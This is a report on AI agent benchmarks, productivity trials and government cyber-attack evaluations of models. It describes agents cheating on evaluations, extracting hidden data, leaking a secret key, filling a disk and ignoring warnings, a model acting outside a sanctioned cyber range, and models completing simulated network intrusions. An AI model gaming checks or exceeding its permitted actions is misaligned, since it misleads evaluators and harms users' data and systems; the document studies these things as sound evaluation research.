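*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find the right legal authority and make sure that it is still valid. Lawyers have to do this at work, but bar exam candidates apply the law from memory to facts they are given. Fifteen practising lawyers, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 413 questions about American law, spending about four hours on each.

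In one question, a Virginia haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The refrigeration fails, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt before repairing them. Under the lease, payments are due whatever happens. Can the haulage company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the faults?

Agents have five tools: a web search, a search of court opinions, a page reader, a tool that answers questions about documents the agent has saved, and a tool that submits the final answer. They have up to three hours per question. A rubric lists the items a correct answer must contain, 9.4 on average. The benchmark uses all-pass grading, so an answer counts as correct only if it meets every item. One invalid source also makes the whole answer wrong. The researchers separately report partial credit, the share of the rubric's points that an answer earns.

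They tested 13 models, first with the tools and then with a single answer from memory. These are six of the results:

| Model | All-pass, without tools | All-pass, with tools | Partial credit, without tools | Partial credit, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3% | 38.5% | 58.0% | 85.6% |
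| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9% | 15.5% | 48.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Without tools, the best model's score dropped by four-fifths. Remembering the law, which is mostly what a bar exam tests, was therefore not enough for this work. Part of the drop probably came from having to cite specific authorities, which is much harder to do from memory than stating a rule. Partial-credit scores fell far less, so the models still knew a good deal of the law.

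More searching didn't make models more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls per question, and Kimi K2.6 made about 112. Opus, Kimi and Grok 4.3 all failed a question about trailers. Opus cited eight valid authorities but missed one rubric item. Kimi met every rubric item after 174 tool calls but cited no authority. Grok earned 76% of the points without searching the court opinions.

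Under all-pass grading, an answer fails if it misses a single detail, but many of the failures were serious. About 41% of the failures missed an item that the lawyers had given the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met the whole rubric and failed only because of a bad source. The models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, for example where courts disagree. They passed 20.4% of those questions and 29.9% of the others.

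GPT-5.4 graded the answers, which could have been a weakness, given how generously GPT-4o graded the Polish judgments. To check the grading, Drozdov and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with three lawyers on 341 rubric items from 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the lawyers on 87.4% of the items, while the lawyers agreed with one another on 83.4%. For whole answers, the figures were 86.7% and 87.9%. GPT-5.4 was slightly stricter than the lawyers, so it probably did not inflate the scores. The check was small, but it would reveal a grader that is much too generous.

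The benchmark has no human score, so a score of 42.9% doesn't show that models are worse than lawyers, though it is too low for anyone to use the answers unchecked. The rubrics list what the lawyers considered necessary, but they don't measure how often another lawyer would include all of it in one attempt. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports on an earlier study by the same company, Vals AI, in which AI tools matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy in legal research, but that study used different questions and grading.

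Newer models score higher on the live results page, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 55.77%, followed by three models with 55.29%. These percentages are consistent with the private test set of 208 questions, on which first and second place differ by one question. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.75% there, so the best result had risen by about 12 points since the original study. Family law remained the hardest field, averaging 15.9% across all models, compared with 48.8% for health law.

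### A client's files

Harvey, a company that develops AI agents for legal work, released a benchmark for such agents with 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). In each task, the agent receives a client's files and a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and must produce a finished document.

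One task concerns the fictional sale of a software company for $458 million. Some of the company's contracts have clauses that take effect when its owner changes. The agent has to find these clauses among eight important contracts and many less relevant files, judge the risk each poses to the sale, and write a memo for the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues that the task's writers planted in the files. One criterion is whether the memo notes that one licence would stop being exclusive after the sale.

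Harvey also uses all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either of the other two could change the terms of the deal. This is right if the client acts on the report without further review. In a law firm, a senior lawyer would normally review it first, and a draft that meets 55 of 57 criteria could save that lawyer a lot of time. But the reviewer doesn't know which two criteria the draft fails, and an omission is harder to notice than a mistake.

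The launch page gives no results. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) tested 28 models on 120 private tasks in July. Claude Fable 5 came first, passing 14.2% of the tasks and meeting 93.6% of the individual criteria. Thirteen models passed no tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, ranks Gemini 4 Argon first, with 27.08% of tasks passed and 96.3% of criteria met.

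The large gap between these two figures arises mostly because small chances of failure compound across many criteria. Harvey's public tasks have about 60 criteria each. A model that met each criterion with probability 0.963, independently of the others, would meet all 60 only about 10% of the time (0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10). Gemini 4 Argon met all the criteria more often than that, so its misses were probably concentrated in some of the tasks.

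Under all-pass grading, one criterion that no answer can meet also makes a task impossible to pass. Harvey removed 17 such criteria before the November results. If each had been in a different task, they would have made 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass.

The rise from 14.2% to 27.08% does not measure progress, because the two companies used different harnesses and judges, and Vals AI warns against comparing their results. The rankings also depend heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5% of Harvey's tasks in the Vals AI results, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, was within one question of first place in legal research. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) notes that Harvey, which built the benchmark, is itself a participant in the market, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies whose models are ranked contributed to it. The independent runs reduce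 this concern, but Harvey still chose the tasks and criteria.

### Ninety minutes at a terminal

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents partial credit for work on the command line. Its 46 tasks include repairing broken software for scientific data, reproducing experiments and playing long games. Each task's score is the weighted average of several graded parts. Agents have 90 minutes per task. Most of the points depend on harder, hidden examples, to stop agents from writing code that handles only the visible ones.

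Of the 17 models tested, Grok 4.5 did best. It scored at least 0.95 on 28.3% of the tasks (13 of 46) and got a perfect score on 19.6% (nine). Ten models never got a perfect score. Across all models, 6.4% of runs scored at least 0.95. Another 62.8% made real progress that a pass-or-fail benchmark would have counted as failure.

Li and colleagues classified 660 of the failed runs. In 79% of them, the agent was still working when time ran out. A longer limit would probably have helped some of these runs, but most were not close to finishing, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. In 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own before succeeding. Seven models stopped working on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left, apparently treating it as finished.

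The scores are low partly because the researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks repeatedly and adjusted the difficulty until the tasks were challenging for it. The benchmark is therefore useful for ranking models and studying how they fail, but the absolute scores are weak evidence of how well models do terminal work in general.

The four benchmarks of long tasks show the same gap between progress and completion:

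| Benchmark | Leading model and date | Fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Legal Research Bench, 413 questions | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 42.9% | 85.4% |
| Harvey's benchmark, run by Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026 | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | Grok 4.5, October 2026 | 19.6% | 51% |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because each benchmark divides its tasks into parts differently. Within a row, partial credit is more informative for someone who will check and complete the agent's work, while someone who leaves the agent to work alone needs the figure for full completion.

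### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon, which combines a model's results on tasks of very different lengths into one number. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need much less time or much more.

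To find the horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes people, runs the model on all the tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve gives the probability of success p for a task of length t:

```
p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log2(t / h)))
```

Here h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from eight hours to 16.

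On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Two points are enough to determine the curve, and therefore to estimate the model's success rate on a 16-hour task. The following is arithmetic from METR's two figures, not a result that METR reported:

```
doublings from 27 to 289 minutes:    log2(289/27)   ≈ 3.42
fall in log-odds from 80% to 50%:    ln(0.8/0.2)    ≈ 1.386
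b = 1.386 / 3.42                                    ≈ 0.405 per doubling

doublings from 289 to 960 minutes:   log2(960/289)  ≈ 1.73
log-odds at 16 hours:                −0.405 × 1.73  ≈ −0.70
success rate at 16 hours:            1/(1 + e^0.70) ≈ 33%
```

The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It would fail one in five tasks lasting 27 minutes, but would finish about a third of those lasting two working days. The 50% horizon of nearly five hours is very misleading for someone who needs reliability, and even the 80% horizon allows too many failures for most jobs. Someone who can retry may find a one-in-three chance on a very long task quite useful.

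In January 2026, METR moved to a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because estimating a 50% horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail too few.

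METR's results also come mainly from software tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* compares its findings with METR's and concludes that the pattern carries over only in part. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success also depended on what a task required, such as reacting quickly or checking an image. A 12-hour horizon for software therefore doesn't imply the same horizon for office work.

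### When an agent cheats

An agent can get a good score without doing the task, for example by finding the answers or exploiting a gap in the checks. Evaluators who count such a run as a success may credit the model with an ability it doesn't have, but those who count it as a failure may miss an ability it does have, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating.

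How evaluators treat runs with cheating can matter more than any difference between models. In June 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on this choice. METR did not consider these figures robust, and the upper one is far beyond the 16 hours that its tasks can measure.

The range is so wide partly because the curve is shallow. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve were as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's, moving the horizon from 11 hours to 270 would correspond to raising the success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to about 87%. (This too is a calculation, and the steepness is an assumption.) The difference in success rates is still large, but much less dramatic than the 25-fold difference in the horizon.

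Benchmark developers try to close loopholes in their scoring before they publish. For *OSWorld 2.0*, they looked for ways an agent could earn credit without satisfying the request. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the harness checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass. They found such problems by reading the runs and having coding agents attack the checks, but they expect agents to find more weaknesses over time.

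It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. In the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 that the developers examined, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. A skilled office worker might also write a script to avoid an hour of clicking. But a script becomes a problem when it reads data the user did not mean to share or skips a warning the interface would have shown.

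In some runs, agents did damage that the completion score does not measure. One agent published a project on a code-sharing site with a secret access key in one of its files. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. A third repeatedly force-quit an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

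Such conduct makes a score harder to interpret as a measure of ability. It is also evidence relevant to the argument from capability to hazard, because the third premise is partly about whether a model's own conduct can make its ability harmful. Nobody had asked these agents to do anything harmful. But the accounts and files were imitations, and the agents had no supervisor to stop them, so these runs can't show how often the same behaviour would cause harm in a real workplace.

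## Experiments and field studies with programmers and lawyers

Agents in benchmarks work alone, but most programmers and lawyers who use a model give it part of a job, check what comes back and do the rest themselves. A benchmark score is a poor guide to how well this works, because even a capable model can slow a person down if checking its output takes longer than doing the job, and a weaker model can help if its mistakes are easy to spot.

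A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Researchers choose at random which people or tasks get a model, then compare the results with and without it. If people chose for themselves, the most eager or skilled might use the model more often, and their better results would look like an effect of the model.

An early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could, some with GitHub Copilot and some without. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed-up from Copilot in that trial at 56%, but objects that few programmers do such work for a living and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

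### METR's trials with experienced programmers

Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks in total, and the AI tools were those available between February and June 2025.

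Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw gap was 34%, but the researchers adjusted for difficulty because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. The programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Individual reports of time saved or lost, like those of Piper and her readers, are therefore weak evidence.

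Screen recordings and interviews suggest some causes of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. The trial was too small to separate these causes, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Programmers with AI also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast, so a company that measured output in lines of code would have recorded a large gain despite the slowdown.

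These results are now out of date because the models have improved so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original group's time by 18% and the new group's by 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the original group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new group.

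METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A made-up example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take nine hours and two take one hour:

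```
all ten tasks:       with AI 8×9 + 2×1 = 74 hours, by hand 100   → 26% saved
without those two:   with AI 8×9       = 72 hours, by hand  80   → 10% saved
```

The coin toss is still fair for the eight remaining tasks, but it can't correct for the two that the programmer never submitted. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Programmers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done by hand.

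METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, tries to estimate how much larger. It arrives at a speed-up of about 20% using values chosen to favour a high result, and the author doesn't offer this as a best guess. No reanalysis can show what happened on tasks outside the data.

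METR is considering other methods, including fixed tasks and short, better-paid experiments. It has also surveyed people about how AI affects their speed and the value of their work. METR (2026) calls such surveys "flawed but useful", since respondents find complex numerical questions hard to answer accurately.

### Trials with law students

Legal work is harder to grade than a finished programming task, so the legal trials measure quality as well as speed. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave law school exams to students with and without GPT-4. The model helped on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz then tested GPT-4 on realistic legal tasks. Students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

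Newer tools did better. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on documents it retrieves. The trial ran in October and early November 2024, according to its registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*. Each of the 127 law students did six tasks, such as writing a client email or analysing a complaint (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent.

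Both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks, by 10 to 28% with o1-preview and 8 to 15% with Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Students also finished five of the six tasks faster, by 12 to 28% with o1-preview and 14 to 37% with Vincent. Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks, but the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, the only business contract in the trial.

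The productivity figures are larger and harder to interpret. The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports gains of up to 140% with o1-preview, while the published abstract gives a range of 50 to 130% across both tools. If productivity means quality per hour, combining the best results for quality and time gives a gain of about 78% (1.28/0.72 ≈ 1.78). The researchers may have averaged each student's own ratio, in which case a few very fast students could raise the average a lot. The separate figures for quality and time are safer to use.

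Graders found 11 hallucinations, such as invented sources, in work done with o1-preview, four in work done without AI and three in work done with Vincent. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), from vLex, the company that sells Vincent, describes Vincent's result as fewer hallucinations "than humans". That claim is based on a difference of one hallucination, with about 250 assignments in each condition. The higher count for o1-preview is more worrying because its users' work was also better written, and a busy reader may check polished work less carefully.

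In a later trial at Minnesota, about 100 students worked on the same task in several stages. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to pull together the source material did that part 50 to 70% better than the others. They also did better on the next part, which everyone completed without AI. In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

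All four trials used students, and there doesn't seem to be a published randomised trial with practising lawyers. An experienced lawyer may catch more of a model's errors but may also gain less from using it. METR's first trial suggests that results for learners may not apply to experts.

### More code, few more releases

Field studies can follow thousands of people for years, but participants choose when to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes a programmer proposes for a project, and it is merged when it is accepted into the project.

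The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then adjusted for the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if adopters' output rises by 50% while the other developers' output rises by 25%, the estimated effect is 1.50/1.25 = 1.2, a gain of 20%.

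This method gives their main estimate, that output at the April 2026 level of AI use is 1.46 times what it was earlier. Two stricter methods compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI. They give average gains of about 14% and 18% over all the months after adoption, and neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with practice. That is plausible, but the most enthusiastic developers may also have changed their habits in other ways when they adopted AI.

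The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers added more features and bug fixes, so the extra pull requests were not just old work cut into smaller pieces. Gains were about 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the estimate was statistically uncertain. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed people down in large, mature projects. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so an ordinary firm would probably gain less.

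Human review did not keep up with the added code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss a security weakness that nobody had noticed yet.

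Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from writing code to releasing software. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. These are their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own:

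| Stage of production | Output compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The last row leaves out any contribution from agents that work on their own, because they cannot release software directly, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*. On four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or users may take longer to find them.

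Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing or testing, and more of one is a poor substitute for more of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25. A value of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. If code X and human effort H carry equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output Y of one stage is:

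```
Y = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)      (−3 = 1 − 1/0.25)

X = 1,  H = 1:           Y = 1
X = 2,  H = 1:           Y ≈ 1.21
X without limit, H = 1:  Y ≈ 1.26
```

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26% if human effort stays the same. Repeating this over several stages shrinks the gain further.

Estimates for programmers as a whole can be much smaller still. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

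The same problem affects claims about AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that researchers' total output at least doubled, if each line is as good and as concise as before. The extra lines in METR's own first trial are a good reason to doubt that assumption. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

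### Novices, experts and attackers

If models help novices most, more people may become able to cause harm, whereas helping experts most lets people who are already dangerous do more. The legal trials lean towards the first pattern. With GPT-4, the least skilled students gained most wherever the model helped at all, and in Minnesota it was the strong drafts that sometimes got worse.

The evidence from programmers is less clear. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. In Demirer and colleagues' study, agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. But the least active averaged 0.4 commits a week and the most active 20.7, so the least active gained roughly one commit a week and the most active about 13. Also, a developer who rarely posts public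 code may still be highly skilled.

The people in these studies had all studied law or knew how to program, so they were not novices in the sense that matters most for misuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has a more suitable design, comparing novices who use models, novices who don't, experts, and models working alone on computer-based biology tasks with both useful and harmful applications. Testing models alone matters because a novice may ignore a correct answer or lead the model to change it. But success on these tasks does not establish that a novice could do the laboratory work.

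Controlled studies in computer security deal mainly with defence. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people detect phishing emails or intrusions with a model's help. With its help, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) concerns a tool for security administrators. There doesn't seem to be a published controlled trial of how much models help people attack computer systems, although companies or governments may have run some privately. The size of that effect is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from a 20% or 40% gain in ordinary programming.

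Some of the bottlenecks in lawful work would barely slow an attacker, who doesn't need a maintainer to approve the code or thousands of users to choose it over a rival program. But harmful projects have slow steps of their own, such as finding a worthwhile target, staying undetected and turning access into money. If a person still has to do one of these steps, the weak-link argument applies, and unlimited help with the code may add little. An agent that could do every step would remove that limit.

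Defenders face most of the ordinary bottlenecks, since a company that uses a model to write a security fix still has to test it, approve it and get customers to install it. In law, according to an analysis that applies Narayanan's framework, the speed of judges, lawyers and clients limits how far AI can accelerate legal processes while people stay involved. That limit slows the resolution of cases but doesn't stop someone from filing many more weak claims, which other people then have to read.

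People can also remove a bottleneck by checking less, as the company in He and colleagues' study did when it let more code through without human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made with AI in its sample of open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Less review makes harm from errors more likely and could help an attacker slip malicious code into a project.

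## Safety evaluations of hacking ability and of agents given hostile instructions

Government institutes and companies have measured how well models attack simulated computer systems by themselves. These tests bear directly on the argument's second premise, that an ability shown on ordinary tasks carries over to harmful ones. They don't measure how much models help people attack systems, because no human attacker takes part, and there may be no published trial that does.

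### How evaluators stage an attack

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a format from security competitions in which the model must retrieve a piece of text (the flag) hidden in a deliberately flawed system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, sorts its challenges by the skill a person would need. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British science ministry (DSIT), reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

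Each capture-the-flag challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks where an agent must complete a whole attack. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also cites the challenges' poor realism and lack of defensive monitoring as reasons to move beyond them.

Evaluators usually run these tests without the safeguards that make a model refuse requests or that block its actions, because a refusal would hide an ability that an attacker might still reach with a jailbreak. The results therefore describe the underlying model, and an ordinary user of the public product would get much less help.

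Evaluators also have to choose how far to isolate the test. AISI gave agents live internet access in some runs so they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that the instructions specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet, and that one of its models then took unsanctioned actions outside the range.

### A 32-step intrusion

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of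 10 attempts.

The difference between three successes and six could easily be chance, since each version had only ten attempts. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The April version could not complete it, while the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

An attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give:

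```
chance that all five fail:           0.7^5     ≈ 0.17
chance that at least one succeeds:   1 − 0.17  ≈ 0.83
```

If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 99%. These figures are imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five could be anywhere from 29% to more than 99%.

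Retrying is also cheap. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one long attempt at a range cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. But weaker models are less likely to succeed on each attempt, so price alone does not show which model an attacker would get most from.

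It is more reasonable to assume that attempts are independent on the range than against a real company. The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks much of the defensive software that companies use, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the agent. A real security team that noticed the first attempt could make the next four much harder. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

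Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report and 3 of 10 in a later one. These results are evidence against Mythos Preview being unique, but they make its reported ability more credible, because a second company's model has it too.

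The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation for why two companies reached this level at nearly the same time. The institute believes that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, without developers training for it. If so, a company can't easily improve its programming agents without also making them better at attacking systems. This is the most direct support for the second premise for code, and there is no equivalent support for the bar exam.

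### Doubling times

AISI also calculates time horizons at an 80% success rate for its shorter cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. The horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time for software tasks, 4.2 months, from METR's data.

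Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI can't tell from these tests by how much. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, whereas attempts at the ranges can use up to 100 million. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of length for the rest.

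Cheating complicates these measurements as it does METR's. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones contains weaknesses that its designers planted for an attacker to find. In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated research company with three separate sections and protective software on its machines. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research section, and it received no other guidance.

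| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

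An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to finishing The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, so success against a weak network was a poor predictor of success against a stronger one.

AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast proved wrong within the year, although the people who made it knew both the range and the models well.

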